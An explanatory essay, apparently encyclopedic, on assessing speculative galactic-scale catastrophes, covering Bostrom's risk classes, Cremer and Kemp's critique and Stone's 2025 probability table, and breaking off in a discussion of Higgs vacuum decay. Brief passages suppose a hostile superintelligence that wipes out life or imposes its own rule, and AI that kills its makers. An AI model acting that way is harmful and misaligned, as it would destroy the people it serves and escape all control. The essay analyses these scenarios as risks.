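# Can speculative far-future catastrophes from advanced technology be assessed?

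## What are these risks, and how has existential-risk research treated them?

Existential-risk research studies events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most of it concerns threats to a single planet over the next hundred years or so, usually nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. A smaller body of writing concerns the much more distant future, and whether technology far beyond ours could destroy a civilisation spread over many stars, or everything in the part of the universe that civilisation could reach. The possible causes include machines that copy themselves from star to star, exotic forms of matter that convert whatever they touch into more of the same, and a change in empty space that would tear every atom apart. Some writers also fear dangers that nobody has imagined yet. As far as anyone knows, no such event has ever happened, and several may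 be physically impossible, so the ordinary ways of measuring risk are of little help.

### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes both extinction and survival in a permanently crippled state. A world war with conventional weapons, however terrible, does not count because humanity could recover from it.

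A galactic existential risk is an event that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. A settlement on Mars would protect humanity against an asteroid, and settlements around a thousand stars would protect it against a supernova, but galactic existential risks remain however far a civilisation spreads.

People use "probability" to mean two different things in this subject, which causes a good deal of confusion. One is an observed frequency. For example, Bostrom cites an estimate, based on real impacts, that a body a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once every half million years. The other is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. A physicist who gives one chance in a million that a certain particle could destroy the Earth is reporting a credence, even if a long calculation went into it, because there is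 no sample of such catastrophes to count.

Bostrom bases existential risk on credence, the probability people assign to an outcome given what they know. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, yet Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on the knowledge they have at the time. This seems right for decisions, but it oddly implies that a risk can disappear because somebody finishes a calculation, while nothing else in the world changes. It also implies that ignorance alone can create a risk of far-future catastrophe, and a sceptic may reasonably ask how much.

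Deep uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes or their probabilities are unknown or disputed, makes that question harder. An insurer pricing the risk of a house fire has a list of outcomes and a record of how often each occurs, but no such list or record exists for how a civilisation ten million years old might end.

The last basic idea is arbitrarily advanced technology, meaning technology limited only by the laws of physics. It lets a writer set aside questions of engineering, cost and time. If nature can produce an event somewhere, then a civilisation with enough energy and skill could presumably produce it on purpose. But nobody has the complete laws of physics. Physicists have not yet joined quantum theory to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and some of the more frightening proposals depend on that missing physics. The limits of such technology are therefore partly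 unknown.

### From a fear to a scenario

Suppose somebody fears that a vastly superior intelligence will one day plunge the universe into chaos. Nobody can argue for or against this claim, because it fits whatever astronomers have seen or could have seen. To make it testable, that person has to say what would physically change, what would trigger the change, how it would spread and what traces it would leave.

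Vacuum decay is an example. Times Higher Education's *The end is nigh* explained it to general readers by comparing a field that fills all of space to a ball resting in a hollow, unable to roll further down without a violent shove. A future particle accelerator might deliver that shove and push the field over the rim in one tiny spot. The resulting bubble would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy the whole galaxy as it expanded. The picture is crude, but physicists can investigate whether there is a lower valley beyond the rim, how hard a shove it would take to get there, and whether natural events have already delivered one as strong without ill effect.

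Physicists assessed the fear about the atomic bomb in the same way. Once "the bomb might burn up the world" had become a claim about a runaway reaction in air, they could calculate whether the reaction would sustain itself, and they soon dismissed the idea, as Beard and Torres (2024) record in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. Beard and Torres also think the lack of known mechanisms helps explain why human extinction is such a recent idea. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everybody was the second law of thermodynamics, the gradual loss of all usable energy.

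A known-physics scenario is a catastrophe with a stated mechanism that established physics allows. One example is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local materials. Somebody could program it to attack every inhabited system it finds. Such a machine is far beyond present engineering, but no law of nature rules it out. The dispute is about whether anyone would build one and whether its targets could defend themselves.

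An unknown-physics scenario also has a stated mechanism, but it works only if an untested physical theory is true. One example is the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of strange quark matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact, so that one small lump would eventually consume the Earth. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary nuclei, which nobody has shown, and the lump would have to attract nuclei. Times Higher Education reported that quark matter was expected to repel ordinary matter, but that nobody could yet be sure. An experiment or a better theory could show whether the danger exists.

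An unspecified danger is a feared outcome for which nobody has stated a mechanism. A pure example is the claim that a superintelligence will wreck a galaxy in some way that no human has thought of. No experiment bears directly on this claim, and the only arguments available are indirect, such as those based on how often science has turned up unpleasant surprises. Dismissing all such fears would be a mistake, since nuclear war was an unspecified danger in 1890, when nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. But the fact that nobody can refute a claim is not evidence for it.

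### Bostrom's classification of 2002

In his paper, Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes, whose names play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper." Three of the definitions depend on posthumanity, his term for a society of beings whose capacities technology has greatly enhanced.

| Class | What happens | Entries relevant to far-future catastrophes |
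|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose | Simulation shutdown (third of eleven), "something unforeseen" (seventh), physics disasters (eighth) |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | "Something unforeseen" |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable | "Something unforeseen" |
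| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value | Destruction by an extraterrestrial civilisation, "something unforeseen" |

Bostrom ordered the bangs roughly by how probable he thought them, though he meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. Simulation shutdown ranks surprisingly high, in third place, behind nuclear war and ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. He reasoned that future civilisations may have enough computing power to run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors. If they do, almost all minds like ours could be simulated, and people should take seriously the chance that they are living in a simulation and that somebody will switch it off. Bostrom admitted that this might look frivolous next to nuclear war, but he answered that estimates ought to rest on reasons and not on "untutored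 intuition", and that it would be dishonest to leave the risk out until somebody refuted the argument. Simulation shutdown is hard to classify as a risk from either known or unknown physics, because its mechanism is easy to understand but its untested premise is philosophical.

"Something unforeseen" appears in all four classes, with hardly any argument beyond the remark that it would be foolish to be confident of having thought of everything. But the category matters for what Bostrom calls the direct way to estimate humanity's chances, which is to list the ways of failing, give each a probability, and subtract their sum from one. Leaving out the failures that nobody has thought of makes the estimate too optimistic.

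Physics disasters come one place lower, in eighth. Bostrom names three, which he calls "merely illustrations": an accelerator experiment that sets off vacuum decay, one that makes strangelets, and one that makes a small black hole which sinks to the centre of the Earth and starts to swallow it. He says that all three seem impossible according to the best current theories. He also notes that cosmic rays collide in nature at far higher energy densities than accelerators reach, though he allows that something other than energy density might matter. He still ranks physics disasters above natural pandemics and asteroid impacts, which certainly happen, mainly because physicists keep discovering weird phenomena, and one they have not yet discovered might be a more realistic danger.

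The entry therefore ranks high almost entirely because of an unspecified danger, listed under a heading that names unknown-physics scenarios, and not because of vacuum decay or strangelets. Including that danger here also looks like double counting, because undiscovered ways for science to destroy the world already have their own entry one place higher. A reader who kept only the three named accidents would presumably have to move the entry below asteroids.

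Bostrom discusses a civilisation spanning galaxies only among the whimpers. If humanity becomes one, he writes, it may one day meet hostile aliens with better technology, or be affected if one of their physics experiments triggers vacuum decay. He classes this as a whimper because so large a civilisation would take a long time to destroy. He then sets it aside as something "we can safely delegate to future generations", since nobody can do anything about it now. He leaves supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and outbursts from the galactic centre off his list as too unlikely to destroy humanity.

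### How much room the later and earlier books gave them

Bostrom referred readers to the philosopher John Leslie for more detail on several of the bangs. Leslie's 1996 book, *The End of the World*, had covered much of the same ground, surveying dangers from disease to high-energy physics experiments. A Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later*, reproduces his list. It begins with seven risks that people already recognised, with nuclear, biological and chemical warfare at the top, followed by a group of natural disasters that people often overlook, the last of which is "Something-we-know-not-what". Leslie arranged the list by how familiar each danger was and where it came from, so its order is a poor guide to likelihood.

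Exotic physics nevertheless got serious attention in this literature. Times Higher Education's *'Doom soon' scenarios*, an essay along Leslie's lines, names just three ways humanity could go extinct quickly: pollution, germ warfare and vacuum decay. The doomsday argument, which *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) credits to the cosmologist Brandon Carter, made authors willing to list vacuum decay with the other two. Roughly a tenth of all the humans who have ever lived are alive today. That is a fairly ordinary position in human history if humanity dies out soon, but if humanity colonises the galaxy, people alive today may be among the earliest 0.001 per cent, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Those who accept the argument conclude that they should raise their estimates of the risk from every threat that could end humanity early.

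There are two problems with using the doomsday argument to rank vacuum decay higher. First, the argument favours all early endings alike, so ranking them still requires direct evidence about each. Second, it gives no support to a catastrophe that strikes a galactic civilisation late in its history, because we would be just as improbably early in a species that fills the galaxy and then perishes as in one that survives. The essay acknowledges this, and says that "soon" means before colonisation has got far. Bostrom went further. He thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory, but that our actual situation fails some of the conditions for applying it.

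The books of the next decade continued to discuss accelerator accidents but usually ranked them well below other dangers. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave them a chapter of *Our Final Century* (2003). He thought such accidents very unlikely, but wrote about them because the stakes could extend beyond the Earth. His main worry was biology, where a single malicious or careless person might soon be able to kill millions. The American judge Richard Posner gave accelerator accidents proportionately more space. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he chose a strangelet accident as one of four cases for close study, with asteroids, global warming and bioterrorism. He wanted to see how cost-benefit analysis could be applied to a tiny probability of an enormous loss, and chose strangelets because they were a clear example, not because he thought such an accident likely.

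*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) was the first big academic collection. Its foreword recalls a lecture in which the young H. G. Wells called it impossible "to show why certain things should not utterly destroy and end the human race". In one of the book's twenty-two chapters, the physicist Frank Wilczek, who had helped write a safety review for an American accelerator, tried to show why accelerators should not cause such a disaster. He treated accelerator disasters as imagined troubles, in contrast to real ones. The book also covers more than extinction. Its definition of a global catastrophe includes disasters that kill a large part of humanity but leave survivors, so war, climate and disease get more pages.

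Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the best-known recent survey, discusses dangerous experiments briefly, near the end of its chapter on future risks. Ord ranks artificial intelligence as the greatest risk, followed closely by engineered pandemics. In his table of estimates, he rates unforeseen dangers as a greater risk than nuclear war. Like Bostrom's paper, the book gives much more weight to unspecified dangers than to specific physics scenarios.

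These rankings don't show that galactic catastrophes are improbable. Ord estimated risk over the next hundred years, and Bostrom's conclusions about the greatest dangers concern a couple of centuries at most. No galactic civilisation will exist by then, so the rankings leave out threats to one. The surveys covered what accelerators might do to the Earth because physicists were building them. Hardly anyone asked what happens when a million star systems each have far better machines and a billion years to use them.

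More recent work has moved further from the question. Beard and Torres describe three overlapping waves of research. The first, centred on Bostrom, was based on a vision of technological transformation. The second grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its interest in the value of the very long-run future. The third draws on disaster studies and environmental science to study how global systems fail. Researchers in this wave, who might study how a crop failure leads to political collapse, have little professional reason to think about vacuum decay.

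### Cremer and Kemp's critique

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), two researchers in the field, make the most thorough critique of its methods. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the beliefs that posthuman ways of living have great value, that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that the effects of present choices on the far future can outweigh all their other effects. They doubt that most people share this outlook, and they argue that it has become part of the field's definitions.

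Bostrom and Ord both define existential risk by the loss of humanity's "potential", and a third definition refers to the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Cremer and Kemp ask how large, permanent and probable the loss must be to qualify, which none of the definitions specifies. They also object to Ord's plan, under which humanity would first make itself safe from existential risk and then reflect at leisure on what its potential is. They consider this circular because nobody could know humanity was safe without first deciding what there was to lose. They grant that extinction is a much easier case, since people with very different values agree that it would be bad. They propose separating the study of how catastrophes and extinction might happen from the ethics of extinction and of different futures.

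The objection is stronger for a galactic civilisation. The definition of a galactic existential risk doesn't specify whether a civilisation has lost its long-term potential if a probe swarm sterilises half of its million inhabited systems. Vacuum decay doesn't raise this problem because it would leave no survivors. The murder of trillions would also be a horror on any moral view, including those on which humanity has no duty to fill the galaxy. The vagueness therefore seriously weakens claims about stagnation, tyranny or drifting values, but has little effect on claims about total destruction.

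Cremer and Kemp's second complaint is about how the field classifies risks. Researchers separate existential risks from merely catastrophic ones, and Ord separates direct risks from "risk factors" that make other dangers worse. Cremer and Kemp think nobody understands societies well enough to make these distinctions, since economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead. They suspect that, in practice, a danger counts as direct when somebody can tell a complete-sounding story in which it kills everyone, which rewards speculation over data. Researchers who look for a single hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction", and Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord himself calls the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk in his book. They would rather ask how much a given process, in a given state of the world, raises the overall likelihood of extinction,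 and by what plausible routes.

Third, they find the field's risk models crude. Climate scientists and disaster planners break a risk into the hazard itself, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and the side effects of their response. Existential-risk writers mostly list hazards. Cremer and Kemp give the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This does not look like a threat to civilisation on its own, but if a war or a volcanic eruption interrupted the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would return very fast.

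The richer model would help quite a lot with self-replicating probes, since the distance between settlements, their ability to detect an attack and their habits of cooperation would all affect the outcome. For vacuum decay, it seems to add little about the potential victims, because everyone in the bubble's path is exposed and equally vulnerable. We would still need to ask who might set it off and why, and Cremer and Kemp are right that the field has neglected such questions by treating dangerous technology as something that simply arrives.

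Cremer and Kemp's last methodological point concerns expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. They say the field relies on it where it works worst, when probabilities are tiny and mostly guesses. A big enough imagined future can then outweigh any doubt about whether the danger is real. They propose a threshold, or a test of plausibility, to keep attention away from highly improbable or fictional events. Such a test would work well enough for stated scenarios, but it can't be applied to unspecified dangers, which offer no mechanism to examine. Anyone who scored all unspecified dangers as zero in 1890 would have scored nuclear war as zero.

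The replies were mixed. Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, said that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication for fear of offending funders. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, replied there by offering to fund serious criticism, and other grantmakers said they would not hold the paper against Cremer and Kemp. A commenter named Rubi called the paper poorly argued because it took on too much at once and ignored obvious counterarguments. For instance, Cremer and Kemp had written that it was unclear why the field prefers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones when it could ask for bans. Rubi thought they should have set out the case for that preference before dismissing it.

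Cremer and Kemp replied that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad, that they had meant to list open questions as a research agenda does, and that nobody holds the field's founding papers to such a standard. Rubi answered that a paper need not meet every objection but should meet the most obvious ones. That seems fair on technology policy, but it doesn't answer the complaint about definitions. A reader can reject everything Cremer and Kemp say about bans and still be unable to say how much potential a civilisation must lose for the loss to count as existential. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the critique, *Democratising Risk*, in an anthology on global risk and kept its objections to value-laden definitions and to simple lists of threats. They also warn that the field's remedies could do harm.

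Neither side of that argument said much about other stars. The subject came back in 2025, outside the journals, in a long online essay. Its author took up an exchange of blog posts from about a decade earlier on how people might wreck a solar system, and asked which disasters could do the same to a whole galaxy. He or she argued that if even one such disaster is possible, a civilisation of countless independent settlements will almost certainly suffer it eventually. By February 2026 the essay had a sequel and a shorter retelling by another blogger. Bostrom had been content to leave the ruin of a galactic civilisation for later generations to deal with, but the essay's author suspects that the safeguards may have to exist before the first settlers leave for another star.

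## Which catastrophes could destroy a civilisation spread over many stars?

In the 2025 essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, doctoral student Jordan Stone sorted disasters by how far they reach. Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear war affect only one planet. A supernova or a botched attempt to re-engineer a star could sterilise one system or several, but its effects fade with distance. Galactic disasters have no such limit, because they reproduce themselves as they travel or change something every settlement depends on.

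The boundary between local and galactic threats is loose. Stone concedes in a note that anything able to wreck one star system becomes a galactic threat if somebody uses it millions of times. For example, a giant laser owned by one hostile colony is a local danger, but it would become a galactic one if machines built a copy at every star they reached.

### Where the sorting came from

The idea grew out of a popular article by George Dvorsky in Gizmodo, *12 Ways Humanity Could Destroy The Entire Solar System* (2015). It covers disasters including accelerator accidents, moving planets, turning Jupiter into a small star and runaway nanotechnology, with a warning that the ideas are wildly speculative. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, had helped with the article. In *The end of the worlds* (2015), he asked which of these disasters could threaten a civilisation living around many stars,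 and whether any could explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. To explain that, a disaster would have to strike almost every civilisation before it spread, and star engineering and warp drives would be developed much too late to do this. Stone's question has a weaker requirement, since a danger only has to be possible.

Sandberg's main argument is geometrical. Suppose an explosion releases energy E equally in all directions, and people survive if less than e falls on each square metre. The safe distance is r = √(E/(4πe)), so doubling the reach takes four times the energy, and sterilising the space between stars takes something like a supernova. A directed beam reaches further and also affects a larger volume, not a smaller one as Sandberg says. Concentrating the same energy into a hundredth of the sky makes the range ten times longer. The volume affected also grows tenfold,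 because it is a hundredth of a sphere with a thousand times the volume. His conclusion still holds, because a single burst affects a limited volume however it is aimed, and it can't follow people who escape.

To destroy a civilisation spread over many stars, a disaster has to sustain itself and cross empty space. A black hole that swallows a planet, for example, gives off a burst of harmful radiation and then has nothing left to absorb. Sandberg concluded that the threat most likely to destroy a spacefaring civilisation would copy or sustain itself, travel between worlds and tend to follow those who flee, and that greater intelligence would make it worse.

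He also assumed that a civilisation on many planets would have self-sufficient habitats. In a reply that the economist Robin Hanson quoted on his blog Overcoming Bias (2015), the science-fiction writer Charles Stross doubted that a habitat could maintain its machinery and culture with fewer than several million people. If so, a disaster could end a civilisation without killing everyone. Hanson thought the minimum would be lower for robots with small, versatile factories, which seems right for a civilisation that could fill a galaxy.

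### Self-replicating probes

Stross also supplied the best-known galactic scenario, which involves "griefers", an online gaming term for players who spoil the game for others. Cooper, in *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, breaks the griefers' plan into four steps. They build a probe that can repair and copy itself. When the probe reaches a new system, it takes the planets apart and turns them into a swarm of solar-powered computers around the star. The swarm searches nearby systems for oxygen, radio signals and other signs of life. When it finds some, it fires a Nicoll-Dyson beam, a huge array of lasers powered by the star's whole output.

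A laser that could kill everything on a planet many light years away needs no new physics, although Stone, explaining Stross's term "N-D lasers" to a reader, said it meant "N-dimensional" lasers of arbitrary power, perhaps beyond current physics. *Are Dyson Spheres Illegal*, a set of conference slides, calculates the beam from a sphere of transmitters around a Sun-like star, at about a third of the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 150 light years, the beam would be about 100 metres in radius and could heat its target to some 20 million degrees. Cooper writes that such a weapon could destroy an Earth-sized planet in under an hour. An hour of the Sun's entire output would easily kill everything on the planet, but blowing it apart would take about a week.

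This scenario relies on known physics. It requires machines that copy themselves reliably over very long periods, somebody who wants to build them, and victims who can't stop them. Accidents are less plausible. Dvorsky suggests that badly programmed probes might mutate into something malevolent, but Sandberg thinks a stray replicator is unlikely to be fit for space unless it starts among machines that already travel there. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* recounts an argument by Carl Sagan and William Newman that nobody would build such probes, because they behave so much like viruses that they would endanger their own makers. That danger would deter a prudent civilisation but might not deter a griefer.

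Hanson found the scenario unstable for a different reason. Machines that sit quietly and shoot at signs of life would lose out to machines that sometimes switch to rapid growth once they seem to control enough space. After one group succeeded, its rivals would have little chance of stopping it. This is a good objection to griefers as an explanation for a silent galaxy, since fast-growing machines ought to be visible, but those machines would still threaten any civilisation in their path.

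Replicators would be hard to outrun. Sandberg notes that they travel slower than light, so a sufficiently cautious civilisation could in principle stay ahead of them, helped by the expansion of the universe. But a small probe is easier to accelerate than a ship full of people, and he reports that the margin for escape looks very slim.

### Can settlements defend themselves?

In 2025 Stone thought that attack would always beat defence in the end, though he admitted that most people he had talked to disagreed. He argued that countries take centuries to build, yet nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He couldn't think of a defence against a probe that studies its target's defences and redesigns itself to beat them.

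Missiles can cross the Earth in half an hour, but travel between stars takes years even at the speed of light, which weakens the nuclear comparison. One reader of Stone's essay argued that this delay favours the defender, because an attacker has to focus a beam on a small, distant target that can move unpredictably. At 150 light years, the attacker sees the target as it was 150 years ago, and the beam takes another 150 years to arrive. In those 300 years, a habitat in open space that changed its speed by 100 metres a second, less than half the speed of an airliner, could end up almost a billion kilometres from its expected position. A beam wide enough to cover all the places it might be would be weaker than ordinary sunlight. Planets can't dodge, so a civilisation that feared such beams would want to live in habitats.

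An attacker could get round the problem by sending probes closer, but the defenders might then see them. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that a probe has to approach something important before it can do harm, and that copying itself nearby would give off heat that the defenders could detect. The defenders would only need to delay the probe, since they could usually rebuild faster than it could bring in reinforcements. Stone himself later suggested surrounding star systems with debris, which would be dangerous to a fast probe. At half the speed of light, a probe would hit a one-gram pebble with the energy of more than 3,000 tonnes of TNT. It could slow down first, but that would give the defenders more warning.

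Another commenter, under Stone's essay, argued that probes are not a galactic threat because people can defend against them. The commenter wrote that almost nothing allowed by known physics could wipe out a civilisation with a swarm of collectors around even one star. Stone replied that each danger on his list could probably be dismissed by itself, but that together they made a convincing case that at least one or two were possible. This doesn't answer the objection about probes, because if defenders usually win, listing other dangers such as strange matter doesn't make probes more likely to succeed.

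By February 2026 Stone had largely changed his mind. In a sequel, he wrote that fundamental physics probably favours defence, although it is hard to tell by how much. He now thought self-replicating spacecraft might be easy to defend against, unless somebody released them into uninhabited space and they had time to grow. A lone probe attacking an industrial star system will probably lose, but probes that have already converted a million systems could overwhelm it, so the defenders' best hope is to notice the growth early. Beam weapons may raise a smaller version of the problem much sooner. Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024) describes work by the researcher Hibberd on how far from Earth laser arrays of various sizes, built to push spacecraft, would have to be for the planet to be safe.

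### Superintelligence, aliens and dangerous ideas

A hostile artificial superintelligence could use the other dangers deliberately. It would need either far greater abilities than its opponents or a long head start, as well as some physical means of attacking across space. Dvorsky imagines one that turns all available matter into computers, or enforces its own moral rule over the entire galaxy. Stone's worst case is a machine built to end suffering by ending life. Since it would not care about its own survival, it could use weapons that would destroy it along with everyone else.

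If a hostile superintelligence attacked with probes and lasers, the scenario would involve only known physics, and the earlier arguments about defence would apply. Stone also suggests that it would find methods he "couldn't even conceive of", which would make the danger unspecified. One reader replied that any civilisation able to settle the stars would already have its own superintelligence, which would control people's use of dangerous technology, know every weapon an outsider might have, and keep backups everywhere. Stone answered that the first interstellar ship might leave before such a system existed, and that no level of technology would stop vacuum decay. He conceded that later, faster ships could probably catch up with the first, which weakens his point about timing.

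Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter*, gives a reason to doubt that hostile machines destroy most civilisations like ours. Machines that killed their makers and then spread would be as conspicuous as the makers, yet we don't observe any, and none has wiped us out. This counts against hostile AI as the usual fate of civilisations, but it leaves open what the first hostile AI built near us would do.

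Stone considered aliens more dangerous than superintelligence, because they could build a superintelligence themselves and humans have no control over what they do. Aliens are a real danger only if they exist within reach, at the right time, and have some reason to attack. No law of nature forbids any of this. The worrying case is an old civilisation with its machinery already in place, such as the "police probes" that Sandberg imagines enforcing their makers' rules long after the rules were written. Machines that had arrived first would be very difficult to escape. A war between roughly equal civilisations looks less likely, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* cites an analysis by Korhonen that found interstellar war improbable.

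The same paper notes that even listening for aliens could be dangerous, because a message might do harm. In his sequel, Stone calls such dangers memetic hazards and counts them among his four greatest worries. His example is a joke so funny that it kills anyone who hears it, but an idea that persuaded civilisations to abandon their moral aims would also count. Such a hazard would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could outrun it, but settlements could refuse to listen or cut themselves off from one another.

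The idea of a fatal joke has a reasonable basis. Sandberg observes that an attacker who knows more about a target needs less energy to harm it. Hacking is the extreme case, because the right input is enough to do the damage. A message containing a program that takes over any computer running it is a known-physics scenario. The fatal joke, by contrast, is an unspecified danger, since nobody can say what it contains or why it would work. It would also work only if all its victims shared a weakness. Stone doubts that one disease could infect a galaxy full of very different beings, and the same doubt should apply to one joke. He worries that nobody may ever be able to prove that memetic hazards don't exist, but being unable to rule them out is not evidence that they exist.

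### Dangers that need new physics

Strangelets are a clearer case of an unknown-physics scenario. Strange matter might form where extreme pressure breaks protons and neutrons into quarks, perhaps when two neutron stars collide. If a lump of it hit a planet and converted it, the planet might throw out more lumps. In Dvorsky's article, Sandberg considers what would happen if Mars turned into strange matter within an hour and gave off a thousandth of its mass as radiation. He estimates that it would shine about 42 million times as brightly as the Sun for that hour, mostly in gamma rays. This would make the solar system uninhabitable, but the radiation reaching the nearest star would deliver only about as much energy as two seconds of sunlight.

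To spread further, the lumps themselves would have to travel. One thrown out at random would have less than one chance in a hundred billion billion of hitting an Earth-sized planet around the nearest star. But enough milligram lumps to expect a hit would together weigh less than a billionth of Mars, so distance alone is poor protection if a converting planet scatters live fragments at escape speed. Nobody has shown that it would. The fragments would travel slower than light, so people could flee. Stone suggests pushing them away with particle beams or gravitational waves, though using gravitational waves this way is almost as speculative as the strangelets.

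Faster-than-light travel would remove the protection that distance gives a civilisation spread over many stars. A warp drive would squeeze space in front of a ship and stretch it behind, but it would require negative energy. Dvorsky cites a 2012 study in which the ship sweeps up particles on its way and releases them on arrival as a blast that could wreck a planet. In the same article, Sandberg puts the energy needed for a wormhole at roughly that of an equally large black hole, and adds that it might have to be negative. An accident with either would still be local, but somebody could use such a vehicle to attack the whole galaxy before any warning arrived. Stone can think of no defence except hiding.

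Under relativity, travelling faster than light can also mean arriving in the past, so Stone adds the possibility that a civilisation destroys itself before it begins. A commenter on the essay objected that most modern theories of time travel permit only self-consistent histories, in which nobody can go back and prevent a civilisation that already exists. But an attacker from the future could still do harm, provided the attack had always been part of history.

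Altered physical constants are a vaguer danger still. Life depends on constants such as the strengths of gravity and electromagnetism, and in some untested theories these can change. To endanger a galaxy, somebody would have to be able to change one deliberately, and the change would have to spread. Stone does not explain how it would spread, so the danger is unspecified even though the constants are real. With an explanation, it would start to look like vacuum decay, which would also change the laws of physics wherever it went.

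If Bostrom's premise about simulated ancestors is true, a simulation shutdown would end everything at once, without having to spread from star to star, and neither flight nor defence would be possible. Settling other stars does not obviously raise or lower the danger. Stone mentions the possibility half in jest. In *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*, Sandberg discusses a magazine's list of top threats and remarks that nobody was seriously worried about a shutdown.

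### Stone's guesses

For each danger on his 2025 list, Stone guessed the probability that it is possible and the probability that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened. He acknowledged that these were guesses. The last column gives the product of the two.

| Danger | Possible? | Galaxy-ending? | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
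| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Altered physical constants | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Interactions with other universes, including simulation shutdown | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 67.5% |

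If the rows are independent, there is about a 71% chance that at least one of the six physics dangers, from strange matter to other universes, is both real and galaxy-ending. For the whole table the chance is over 99%, mostly because of probes, superintelligence and aliens. Whether a disaster ever happens also depends on whether anyone sets it off, which these figures don't include.

The assumption of independence is clearly wrong. Stone notes that particle decay might follow vacuum decay, which a collision with another universe could trigger. Superintelligence and aliens would kill with weapons from the other rows, and the three highest estimates all depend on whether attack beats defence. But even if the rows overlapped completely, the table would still imply an 80% chance that at least one danger is real, or 50% for physics alone, because that chance can't be lower than the chance of the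 likeliest danger. Anyone who finds the total implausible therefore has to dispute the individual guesses.

Much of this is open to dispute. Societal collapse doesn't obviously spread from star to star. Stone cites Hanson's scenario of descendants who hunt each other to extinction, but Hanson set it in a single solar system, where predators can see and reach nearly all their prey. Stone also rates particle decay at 100% for ending a galactic civilisation, although the text calls that outcome unlikely unless the reaction can spread by itself.

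The total also depends on the choice of rows. Stone puts five physical constants in one row at 10%. If he had given each constant its own row at 10%, together they would have contributed 41%, and the physics total would have risen from 71% to 81% with no new evidence. Assigning a flat 10% to every speculative risk will bring the total close to 100% if the list is long enough.

The commenter on Stone's essay also objected that, apart from probes, his dangers depend on shaky premises about physics. Stone again relied on their combined weight and on how little thought the subject has received so far. Weak possibilities can add up, but only if each has some support of its own, and several of these have hardly any. The commenter suggested a more modest title, about interstellar travel posing "unacknowledged tail risks", which seems closer to what the list can support.

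In February 2026 Stone also gave a lower probability, 20% to 70% "depending on the day", that galactic risks are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation. His old table implies at least 80%, since it gives superintelligence alone 80%. His change of mind about defence explains much of the difference, because without probes, superintelligence and aliens the table's total falls to about 74%. To reach 20%, he would also have to cut his probability for vacuum decay from 50% to 20% or less.

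He noted in 2025 that a conservative figure for the speculative physics would be closer to 1% than 10%. If each of those five dangers has a 1% chance of being possible, the physics total is still 52%, but almost all of it comes from vacuum decay, and the other five together contribute about 4%.

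## Could an advanced civilisation trigger vacuum decay?

Vacuum decay accounts for most of that 52%, and physicists understand it better than the other speculative dangers on Stone's list. They have equations for how it would begin, have calculated a lifetime for empty space, and have studied how somebody might trigger the decay. If researchers can assess any unknown-physics scenario, they should be able to assess this one.

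### Why empty space might be unstable

The Higgs field is the one that might be pushed out of its hollow. It is present even in a vacuum, and its strength determines how heavy most fundamental particles are. According to Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe*, physicists have speculated since the 1970s that the field has a deeper hollow, where its energy would be lower. If it does, our vacuum is metastable, meaning it is stable against small disturbances but is not the state of lowest energy. In the deeper hollow, the Higgs field would be stronger and particles much heavier, so chemistry as we know it could not exist.

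The Higgs potential, V(h), describes this landscape. It is the energy stored in each unit of space when the field has the value h. For large values it is roughly

V(h) ≈ λ(h) h⁴/4,

where λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself. If λ were a positive constant, the potential would keep rising and there would be no second valley. But λ varies with energy, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, drags it down as the energy increases. The measured mass of the Higgs boson sets the value at which λ starts. The mass of the top quark and the strength of the strong nuclear force largely determine how fast it falls.

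With the best current measurements, λ eventually becomes negative. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, puts the hilltop between the valleys at a field value of about 10¹⁰ GeV, about 40 million times today's value. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is roughly the energy in a proton's mass.) The potential drops below the level of our own valley at a field value less than a third larger than the hilltop's.

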